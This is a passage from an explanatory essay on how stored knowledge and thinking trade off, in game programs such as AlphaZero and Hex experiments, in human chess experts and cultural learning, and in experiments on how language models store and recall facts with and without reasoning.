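| Program | Game | Network alone | With search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
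| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |

The programs had different amounts of search, and draws are common in high-level chess, which narrows the rating gaps. These results therefore don't show that search matters three times as much in Go.

Search with little knowledge also does badly. Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program when AlphaGo appeared, played out 100,000 simulated games before each move. AlphaGo's policy network, with no search, won 85% of its games against Pachi. In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, 875 times fewer than Stockfish's 70 million. The saving in computation was much smaller, because AlphaZero's large neural network needed far more computation per position than the quick scoring formula Stockfish used at the time.

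AlphaZero also gained more rating points than Stockfish from extra thinking time. Its better judgement of positions made each extra second of search more valuable, so knowledge and thinking were complements here. They can also be substitutes in the same program, as when a single evaluation by AlphaGo's value network replaced thousands of simulated moves. Which description fits depends on whether the aim is to reach a fixed strength with little compute or to become as strong as possible.

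Programmers were debating search and knowledge long before neural networks became dominant. In 1992, the checkers program Chinook lost a world championship match to Marion Tinsley by four wins to two. Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) concluded in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* that the brute-force methods of the day would not be enough to beat human champions at games as complex as checkers. Brute force seemed to work better in chess. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) reported in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that a chess program searching one move deeper than its opponent scored roughly 80% of the points, apparently at any depth, while in checkers and Othello the benefit shrank with depth. In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) called the steady gains in chess misleading and attributed them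 to peculiarities of chess and of chess programs. That same year, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov examined two, according to Schaeffer (2001) in *A Gamut of Games*.

### An exchange rate from Hex

Those experiments mostly varied the search and kept the knowledge fixed. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) varied both. Jones used Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has simple rules and works on a board of any size, so an experimenter can make the game harder by enlarging the board.

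Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against one another, with 1,024 games per pairing. He set the top of the rating scale using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. The training and matches together took about 600 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards.

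With the amount of search held constant, ten times as much training compute added about 500 rating points, until play became perfect. Each extra row on the board multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones then took snapshots of programs trained on the 9×9 board and varied the size of their search tree from 1 position to 512. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program needed about 15 times less compute during the game to play equally well. The saving stops once the tree is down to one position, because there is no search left to remove.

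Take a program that needs to examine 225 positions per move to reach a certain strength. Call the cost of that search one unit, and suppose that training the network cost a million units. (That price is invented, while the exchange rate is Jones's.) If the network stays the same size, so that each position costs the same to examine, the exchange looks like this:

| Training cost | Positions searched per move | Search cost per move | Moves before the latest increase in training pays for itself |
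|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 225 | 1 | – |
| 10 million | 15 | 1/15 | 9.6 million |
| 100 million | 1 | 1/225 | 1.4 billion |

The first tenfold increase in training takes 9 million extra units and saves 14/15 of a unit of search on every move, so the savings match the extra training after 9.6 million moves. The second takes ten times as many extra units and saves only a fifteenth as much per move, so the program must play 150 times as many moves to make up for it. Someone who wanted a good move in just one position would therefore keep the least-trained network and search more, while a company whose program played billions of moves would want the most-trained one.

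Jones had expected compute during play to be much cheaper than compute during training, so he was surprised at first that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, he believes this is because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play in all the positions it might meet. In the table, a search uses a few units on the current position, while training uses millions to cover the others as well. His experiments don't test this explanation.

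Later work suggests that training teaches a network some positions much better than others. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that networks trained to play Connect Four judged the most common positions best. Those tend to come early in the game, when a conventional solver needs the most time. The networks made larger errors on rarer positions, most of which come later in the game, when the solver finishes quickly. If other games are like this, search needs the least computation in the positions the network judges worst, which would help explain why the two work so well together.

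Neumann and Gros also found that, beyond a certain size, larger networks played checkers and the African game Oware worse. In both games, many different matches reach the same few endings, so positions that matter little to the result come up often in training. The larger networks had become more accurate about these endings and less accurate about the openings.

The rate of 10 to 15 comes from one small game and may not hold elsewhere. In Jones's tests, the benefit of a larger search tree levelled off for a given network, so search can't make up for an arbitrarily bad one. The value of training also varied between studies. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) measured how strength grew with training compute in Connect Four and a game called Pentago. A program with twice as much training as its opponent won about 59% of the points in those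 games, compared with about 71% in Jones's Hex results. Neumann and Gros could not tell whether the games or the design of the networks caused the difference, and they didn't measure how training trades against search.

### Grandmaster chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues, also at DeepMind, tested how far training could replace search in chess by having a network play without any search. They downloaded 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move and produced 15.3 billion estimates in total. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the best prediction,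 without explicitly considering the opponent's reply.

The largest model Ruoss and colleagues trained, with 270 million parameters, earned a rating of 2895, which they describe as grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It can't have done this by remembering positions, because almost every game soon reaches a position that no one has played before. It also solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data.

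The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was much lower, at 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings may not be comparable between the two groups of opponents, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had help from Stockfish, because it could play aimlessly in won positions. When its five best moves all looked more than 99% certain to win and Stockfish agreed, Stockfish chose the move.

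In a tournament among programs, the network was rated 2299 and the version of Stockfish used to train it was rated 2711. Under the Elo formula, the network would score about 9% of the points against that version. Stockfish's rating rose to 2935 when it could divide about the same total time freely among its moves. Larger networks and more data narrowed the gap between the network and Stockfish, but Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether more of either would close it.

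"Without search" describes only how the network plays. Stockfish spent the equivalent of 8,864 days, or about 24 years, on a single processor making the training data, and nearly all of that time went to searching. The network's knowledge is a compressed record of that search, produced once and available to every copy. The network may also do a kind of thinking during the game, within each forward pass. Among small versions with equal numbers of parameters, those with 16 layers solved far more puzzles than those with 2 or 4, perhaps because each layer can build on the results of the one before.

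Ruoss and colleagues point out that this method needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to produce a student much better than that teacher. AlphaGo Zero avoided this limit because its teacher kept improving. Each new network played better with search than without it, so the network and search together could supply better training data for the next network.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, found a way to store the same sort of knowledge using less computation. They designed a transformer that could learn how each pair of squares is related, since chess pieces act along rows, diagonals and knight's moves. It chose each move in a single forward pass and was rated 2347, slightly above the network of Ruoss and colleagues, with about 30 times less computation. Its training data also came from search. An earlier program had produced 500 million games while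 examining 600 positions for every move, or roughly 60 trillion positions in total.

Stored knowledge can succeed where a very long search fails. In one game against Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero was losing but set up a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the opponent cannot break down. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. Monroe and Chalmers's network rated the position a likely draw and found the only move that saved the position, and the game was drawn. A fortress is hard to detect by search because nothing happens in it for a hundred moves. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example to illustrate their network's strengths, so it doesn't show how often this occurs.

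### How far the results carry over

Board games make it unusually easy to turn thinking into knowledge. The rules are exact, so a program can look ten moves ahead without making errors about the resulting position. The rules also give the correct result of every game. If some results were wrong, training would build those errors into the program's knowledge, and later searches would rely on them.

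Experiments in a board game are also fast and cost little more than electricity. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in 40 days. A laboratory whose experiments took a week each would have to run about five million at a time to match that rate. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, by learning to predict the consequences of its moves. So a system can learn without being given an exact description of its world, though it still needs a great deal of practice with reliable results, which a game provides.

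The knowledge these programs acquire is also narrow. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that although AlphaZero's design works for three games, a network trained on shogi can't play Go well, so DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game. A system meant to answer questions about law, medicine and engineering must prepare for a far wider range of problems, and if Jones's explanation is right, preparing for all of them takes the most compute. That would favour thinking about each question as it comes, unless the system lacks a fact it needs. Experiments on board games could not have revealed that problem.

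## Human experts: recognition, calculation and inherited knowledge

A programmer can switch off a chess program's search to see how well its network plays alone. Psychologists can't switch off a person's ability to calculate, so they limit it by giving players less time. Recognizing a familiar pattern takes a second or two, while calculating several moves ahead can take minutes. If strong players play almost as well with less time, much of their strength probably comes from stored knowledge.

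The idea goes back to the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, whose 1946 book examined how chess players choose a move. World-class players didn't consider many more moves than weaker experts, but they turned to the good ones much sooner. According to Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, de Groot held that the world champion Max Euwe understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon explained this with "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that a master recognizes at a glance and that bring plausible moves to mind.

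### Taking time away from grandmasters

In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon used Garry Kasparov's matches against national teams as a natural experiment. Kasparov, the world champion, faced between four and eight opponents at once, so he had only a fraction of his usual time for each move. He still performed only about 100 rating points below his normal strength. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition contributes far more to play at this level than looking ahead does. After adding four more matches, Gobet put Kasparov's median performance at 2682, but the middle half of his results spanned about 200 points, twice the 100-point drop.

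A drop of 100 points is also larger than it sounds. Under the Elo formula, a player weakened by that much would score 36% against their usual self. *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas, 2007) points out that the drop would have moved Kasparov from first in the world to about tenth at the time of the matches, and to about sixtieth in the rankings when the paper was written. He also had some time to calculate, and could spend most of it on the hardest positions, so the matches don't show how well he would have played by recognition alone.

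In 2004, the psychologist Bruce Burns studied a more severe restriction, blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the time in a normal tournament. Across three samples of blitz tournaments, blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9. This is strong evidence that the same people win at both speeds, but weaker evidence about why they win, because a correlation ignores any loss that all the players share. If every player were exactly 500 points worse in blitz, the correlation would still be perfect. Also, people who know many patterns have probably practiced calculating a lot, and quick calculation helps in blitz too.

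Burns also found that short time limits narrowed the differences between players, but less so among stronger players, which suggested that strong players rely more on recognition. Van Harreveld and colleagues tested this on world championship matches and on games from an online chess server, where players of many strengths compete at different speeds. In both, the difference in skill between opponents predicted the result less well as time limits got shorter. They concluded that calculation matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. However, fast games also produce more accidents, such as running out of time in a winning position, and these alone would make results harder to predict.

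Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst measured the moves rather than the results of games. They took rapid and "blindfold" games, the latter played without seeing the pieces, from six annual tournaments of top grandmasters in Monaco, and compared them with classical games between the same players. They used a chess program to identify blunders, generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's own choice.

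| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | About the same as rapid | 7.63 |

*Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* (Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic, 2010) found that the rapid games averaged 49 moves by each side. In games of that length, a grandmaster would blunder about once every four games at the classical rate and once every three at the rapid rate. Chabris and Hearst took the difference as evidence that calculation matters more than Chase and Simon had allowed. Gobet thought the same figures showed that calculation could hardly be decisive, because blunders had risen by only 36.5% when thinking time fell more than sixfold. He added that nobody could say whether 36.5% was a lot without knowing the blunder rates of weaker players. He also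 said that the program could detect only blunders, while top players lose more games through an accumulation of small errors.

Gobet's argument from the sixfold cut in thinking time has a gap. The number of lines to examine multiplies with every move ahead, so a player who considers three moves in each position loses less than two moves of depth when the time falls to a sixth. Blunders might therefore rise only modestly even if calculation were very important.

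The blunder counts also depend on which chess program is used. Jeremic and his colleagues repeated the count for the same rapid games with a stronger program and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves. They didn't recount the classical games, so the true gap between the two speeds is uncertain. In rapid games from later Monaco tournaments, held from 2002 to 2007, they found 5.84 blunders per 1,000 moves. That is 19% fewer with about the same time to think, while Chabris and Hearst found 27% fewer in classical games than in rapid ones. Jeremic and his colleagues attribute the improvement to the shorter time limits that most tournaments adopted from 2000, which they say forced players to get better at playing quickly. The later competitors also had higher ratings, which may explain some of the fall.

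### Better recognition, deeper planning

Giving players less time cannot separate recognition from calculation if they use one to do the other. An alternative is to study how calculation changes as people gain experience. Chess is too complicated for precise estimates of how far ahead a person is looking, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a version of four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, which is simple enough to model but still lets players plan deeply.

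They inferred the depth by fitting a computer model to people's moves. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes how the model chooses a move:

1. It scores a position by adding up weighted features of the board, with some random noise. Before each move it also drops some features at random, to imitate lapses of attention.
2. It builds a tree of possible moves, always extending the line that currently looks best for both players.
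3. It discards branches with low scores and doesn't return to them.

The researchers find the settings that best reproduce a player's choices, including mistakes, and use them to estimate planning depth. Depth increased with expertise, in the laboratory and among people playing on their phones. Players also overlooked fewer features as they improved. SciTechDaily's report on the work attributes the better planning to faster and more accurate pattern recognition, and quotes Wei Ji Ma, one of the researchers, as saying that a fairly modest amount of practice was enough.

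*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* argues that people new to a game judge it by quickly imagining some play without looking far ahead. For comparison, it uses a model that looks about five moves ahead, with settings that van Opheusden and colleagues had estimated from people with hours of experience at four-in-a-row.

These depths are estimates, and their accuracy depends on the model. Even so, Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, accept that players searched more deeply as their skill grew, although Gobet had spent decades arguing for the importance of recognition. They describe the game as relatively simple, which could limit how far the result applies to chess, but Gobet and a colleague had already found something similar in chess in 2004. Given complex positions, strong masters searched deeper and faster than weaker players, and some measures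 were ten times higher than earlier studies had recorded.

A calculation shows why knowledge and thinking are complements here. Suppose a novice has to consider nine moves in every position, while an expert recognizes the three that matter. If each has time to examine N lines, each reaches a depth of log N / log b, where b is the number of moves considered per position.

| Lines examined | Novice's depth (9 moves per position) | Expert's depth (3 moves per position) | Expert's lead |
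|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 486 (six times as many) | 2.8 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

The same extra time adds 0.8 moves to the novice's depth and 1.6 to the expert's, because the expert wastes less of it. The table, read from the bottom up, also shows that the expert's lead shrinks when both players have to hurry, as van Harreveld and colleagues found. The numbers are invented and real games depend on more than depth, but AlphaZero showed the same pattern when it gained more from extra time than a program with cruder judgement did.

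Knowledge can also make calculation unnecessary. A player who recognizes a lost endgame doesn't need to play it out mentally. In *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997), Gobet described a computer model of chess players in which stored patterns, called chunks, affect search in two ways. They suggest moves, which makes the search deeper, and they supply judgements that allow it to stop early. In simulations the first effect was stronger, so average depth rose with skill. With 150,000 chunks, roughly a grandmaster's stock, stored patterns suggested 85% of the moves the model considered, and general rules of thumb suggested the rest. These percentages show what the theory implies and don't measure any real grandmaster.

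### Knowledge that no one works out alone

Grandmasters discovered few of these patterns themselves. They learned openings and endgames that other people had worked out over centuries. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, and Michael Muthukrishna, an economic psychologist, similarly argue that humans as a species owe their success mainly to culture that accumulates over generations, and much less to the reasoning power of individuals. They describe a society as a "collective brain" in which most inventions are small improvements, new combinations of existing ideas or lucky accidents.

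One of Henrich's examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people lived on, but kept growing weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers had probably missed steps in the traditional preparation that reduce it. Burke and Wills died, while a third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers could not have learned about the enzyme from anything they could see, so they needed a procedure that other people had found by long trial and error.

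Two studies provide more systematic evidence. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tests of space, quantity and cause, but about twice as well as either ape on social tasks, which included learning a solution by watching someone else. In 2013, Muthukrishna and colleagues had ten successive "generations" of participants reproduce a complicated image with unfamiliar software and pass on instructions to the next generation. Some participants could learn from five people in the previous generation and others from only one. By the last generation, the least skilled person with five teachers did better than the most skilled person with one.

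The theory also predicts that larger societies will have more complex technology. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten island societies in the Pacific. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The relationship is loose, since the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19 kinds and Yap, with fewer than 5,000, had 43. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that population size does not explain past changes in technology, and that among hunter-gatherers the environment is often a better predictor.

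A deeper objection is that somebody has to think of the improvements. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, yet their techniques hardly accumulate, so human culture may depend on the very reasoning that Henrich and Muthukrishna play down. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this by asking people to position four weights on a wheel so that it rolled down a track faster. Each person had five attempts and then passed on their last two arrangements to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chains, but people's understanding of what made them fast did not improve. Culture can therefore accumulate good solutions without anyone understanding them, at least when there are few things to adjust and every attempt can be clearly measured, but nobody has shown that something like a jet engine could be developed this way.

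### The burden of knowledge

Each generation has to learn inherited knowledge again, which the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the Hex experiments) calls the "burden of knowledge". As a field advances, newcomers must either study longer to reach its frontier or learn a narrower part of it and work in teams.

In a 2009 paper, he found all of these trends among American inventors. Their age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, their average team size was growing by about 17% per decade, and they were becoming less likely to switch fields. He found a larger change among Nobel prizewinners and other great inventors, who were about eight years older when they began producing major ideas at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning. If the starting age rose from 23 to 31 and people stopped at 65, their productive careers would have shrunk from 42 years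 to 34, a loss of 19%.

These trends could have other causes. Researchers may start later because universities demand more qualifications or because permanent jobs are scarce, and teams may have grown because equipment became expensive and communication became cheap. As a partial answer, Benjamin Jones found that teams were larger and inventors more specialized in fields whose patents built on a larger body of earlier patents. His theory predicts this pattern, and a general fall in the cost of communication wouldn't obviously produce it. The history of physics is also consistent with his theory, since its great discoveries came from unusually young people during the quantum revolution of the 1920s, when much of what older physicists knew had become less useful.

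That episode also shows that the burden doesn't have to grow forever. A good theory can replace many separate results, and students now learn in a few months the calculus that took Newton and Leibniz years to develop. The rising ages suggest that such simplifications haven't kept up with the growth of knowledge, but they don't show how much of the delay is due to knowledge itself.

### What changes when knowledge can be copied

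The way recognition and calculation complement each other in chess is the finding that carries over most directly to AI, because it follows from how a search tree grows rather than from how brains work, but the proportions of the two don't carry over. A person has to hold an imagined position in memory, where it blurs after a few moves, and even grandmasters blunder more when they can't see the board. A program's copy of the position stays exact at any depth. Recognition has different limits too, since the chess transformer that played people at grandmaster level without search had learned from more evaluated positions than anyone could study in a lifetime.

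The burden of knowledge is much lighter for AI systems. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day about 280,000 years. The company paid for that training once, and every copy of the model has the resulting knowledge. One model can also cover fields that would otherwise need a team of specialists. Developers have to pay for training again when they build a new model from scratch, but they can spread the cost over all its users, whereas a university has to educate each physicist separately.

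Copying a model does less for the collective brain. Muthukrishna and Henrich say that a society's rate of innovation depends on how many minds it connects, how accurately people pass on what they know, and how much those people differ. A million copies of one model would connect many minds and pass on knowledge very accurately, but they would differ little because they share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. They would also add nothing to shared knowledge unless someone recorded what each copy learned and passed it to the others through further training or a shared library.

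Even perfect copying transfers only knowledge that someone has already acquired and recorded. A model trained on text could explain how to prepare nardoo if the Yandruwandha method appeared in that text. Otherwise, like Burke and Wills, it would have to learn the method from someone who knew it or run its own tests on the plant.

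## Experiments on facts stored in language models

Reasoning alone can't supply an arbitrary fact, so factual questions are a good way to test where thinking can no longer replace knowledge. Researchers have used these questions to study how language models store facts and how reliably the models can recall them.

### Storing facts takes parameters

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × p × t arithmetic operations, where p is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens. With a fixed number of operations, a developer has to choose between training a larger model on less text and training a smaller one on more. For example, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion.

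In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025), Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues tested whether the best model size for a given compute budget depends on the skill a developer wants. They trained models with between 40 million and 8 billion parameters on nine budgets, starting from the one above. They measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers in 19 sets of factual questions and programming tasks. For each budget, they fitted a curve of error against model size and took its lowest point as the best size.

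A standard formula gives the best model size for general text. Larger models trained on less text did better on factual questions, while smaller models trained on more text did better on programming. The researchers first noticed this in some of the test sets and then confirmed it in the rest.

The training text might have caused the difference, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. Roberts and colleagues tested this by training more models with the share of fact-rich text ranging from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to over 80%. Increasing the share of text relevant to either skill raised the best model size for that skill. But even with equal shares, factual questions still needed a larger model than coding did. The researchers suspect that facts are harder to compress than code. Programs reuse the same structures, whereas learning one person's birthday doesn't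 help a model learn another's.

They had enough compute to run this second experiment only at their smallest budget. Even their largest budget was about 3,000 times smaller than what DeepSeek needed for V4-Pro, by the same formula, and factual questions already favored larger models less strongly at the higher budgets. Programming is also only one kind of reasoning. Still, the result fits DeepSeek's own comparison, in which V4-Pro beat the much smaller V4-Flash by far more on facts than on puzzles. Wang and colleagues also found, in tests of 16 open models on 24 benchmarks, that larger models within a family improved more reliably on factual tests than on reasoning tests, although the models in a family can differ in more than size.

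### Longer thinking and false answers

After training, the facts in a model's weights are fixed, and users can only change how the model retrieves them. Zhao and colleagues tested whether longer thinking helps, using fourteen reasoning models without access to search. The questions came from three sets. SimpleQA covers obscure facts, such as who won a particular award in 2010. FACTS Parametric contains questions like those people type into search engines. FRAMES questions each require several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. The researchers told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They increased the thinking through the developers' own settings or, for some open models, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop.

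Most of the models did not become consistently more accurate with more reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but did not improve further at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but mainly because the smallest allowances had cut its reasoning off before it finished.

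False answers often became more common when models thought for longer. On SimpleQA, they rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, and by 25 points for GPT-OSS-20B. Nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's new false answers (95%) were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort. A few models, including Grok-3 mini, gave fewer false answers when they thought for longer, but in 93% of the cases where Grok-3 mini stopped giving a false answer, it said "I don't know" instead. In both cases, longer thinking mostly changed how willing the models were to answer.

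The written reasoning suggests one way this happens. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B declined to answer at low effort. At high effort, it began with "maybe in 2005" and ended up fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. It also wrote that it could check the person's CV and that it knew of a list on a website, though it could not consult either. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, in which people look for support for what they already believe.

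They also found that GPT-OSS-20B's wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. Because the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, the wrong answers actually appeared after more reasoning at high effort, so these figures don't show that the model settled on a guess earlier, as they concluded.

Taking the most common of 15 answers instead of a single answer didn't add much knowledge either. It left o3-mini's accuracy unchanged. GPT-5 mini's false answers fell by 8 points, again mostly because the most common answer was "I don't know" instead.

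### Facts that a model holds but can't produce

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it. An ordinary test can't distinguish between these failures. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) separated them by giving models the strongest possible hint. The study tested 13 models in two stages on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

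The first stage checks whether the model has "encoded" the fact, meaning the fact is somewhere in its weights. The model receives the text of the Wikipedia page up to the point where the answer appears. It then either continues the sentence or answers a direct question about the fact. Thinking is off so that the model can't deduce the answer. The model attempts each task eight times, and the fact counts as encoded if, on at least one task, more than half of the gradable attempts are correct.

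The second stage tests whether the model can recall the fact without the page. Two questions ask for it in the original direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). The model has to get more than half of its attempts right on all four.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3, two of the strongest models at the time, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without thinking. Among models trained to reason, turning thinking on recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. Thinking also made the models' answers more consistently correct across the eight attempts, which would not happen if it only produced more varied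 guesses, one of which happened to be right.

Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. For Gemini 3 Pro, the researchers compared facts from the most-visited and least-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-visited pages | Least-visited pages | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
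| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

Reverse questions were also harder than direct ones. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Thinking almost closed the gap. On multiple-choice versions, the models did at least as well on the reverse questions as on the direct ones. They could pick the right answer from a list when they couldn't produce it themselves.

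A larger model stores more facts but doesn't automatically recall them better. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while a growing share of the remaining errors came from failed recall. Extra parameters seem to make room for more facts, as Roberts and colleagues' results would suggest.

The gap between encoding and recall comes partly from how the two are defined, though. Suppose that a model has a 92% chance of passing any question about a fact, with or without the page, and that these chances are independent. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 99% of the time but all four recall questions only 72% of the time, a gap of more than 27 points even though it has no particular trouble with recall. A real model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the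 others, so the actual effect must be smaller. The comparison of popular and obscure facts is more convincing, because it used the same tests for both.

The sample is also unusually favourable to the models. Developers tend to prioritize Wikipedia in their training data, and the researchers kept only facts with a single clear answer that a web search could confirm. Even the facts on a rarely visited Wikipedia page are well documented compared with those in a factory's maintenance records or an unpublished experiment. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 with thinking on answered correctly only 41% of the time on SimpleQA, which has harder questions. Those tests don't show how many of the facts it failed to give were missing from its weights, but we shouldn't conclude from the Wikipedia figures that strong models already contain nearly everything worth knowing.

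### Why thinking helps with a simple fact

It is surprising that thinking helps models recall facts. Unlike a proof, a fact such as the venue of a band's first concert has no steps to work through, and models often seem to retrieve such facts before writing anything. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the right option in multiple-choice tests from a model's internal state before it began its answer. On two factual tests, the classifier did well with all three models they examined. On a logic test and a mathematics test, it did little better than always picking the most common option for two of the models, and only somewhat better for the third.

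Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why thinking helps models recall facts, using models whose thinking can be switched on and off. The extra tokens might help by giving the network more computation, regardless of their content, or the content itself might lead the model towards the answer.

To separate the effect of extra computation from the content of the reasoning, researchers let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason about a question, then had it answer with that reasoning replaced by the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the model's accuracy was 20.6% with thinking off and 26.2% with the filler. On EntityQuestions, which has simple questions such as who wrote a given book, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

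The model might perform better in its thinking mode just because it had more practice in that mode during training. To test this, the researchers also included the phrase only once, which puts the model in the same mode with hardly any extra computation. Repeating the phrase worked better, so the computation itself must help.

With its real reasoning, the model scored about 28% on nearly the same set of SimpleQA questions. The empty text therefore provided most of the gain when the model had a single attempt. Gekhman and colleagues were more interested in which facts a model could recall at all, so they mainly counted the questions it answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts. By that measure, empty text never matched real reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, empty text helped more as its length grew to 2,048 tokens, but the benefit shrank steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. A model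 evidently can't keep improving its recall just by running for longer.

A second experiment tested whether the content of the model's reasoning helped it answer. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned in its reasoning and deleted any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then gave the model the remaining facts and asked the question again with thinking off. The model did considerably better than when it was given a meaningless passage of the same length. It still did better when the researchers applied a stricter filter that removed every fact containing the answer. When they inserted the facts in place of the model's reasoning, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as it had with full thinking, using far less computation.

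The researchers call this effect factual priming, after the way one idea makes related ideas easier for people to remember. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name when it answered immediately. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers gave it the list but left out the statement that Birendra was the tenth.

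Priming can also mislead. The researchers used a model with web search to check every fact in the reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the recalled facts were true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which would explain some of that difference even if the false facts did no harm. But a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared several attempts at the same question. The invented CV and website in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning may have had the same effect, with each made-up detail making the model more likely to give the wrong year.

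If models have trouble recalling facts they store, training might help. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to trivia questions. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new questions from the same collection, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on a different set based on Google searches. Its average reasoning length grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and the trained model often reached the right answer sooner.

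Some of the improvement could have come from learning new facts, since the rewards carried information about which answers were right. This is less likely to explain the gain on the Google questions. The score on SimpleQA rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, perhaps because a model of that size hasn't stored many of the facts it tests.

### Turning thinking on and making it longer

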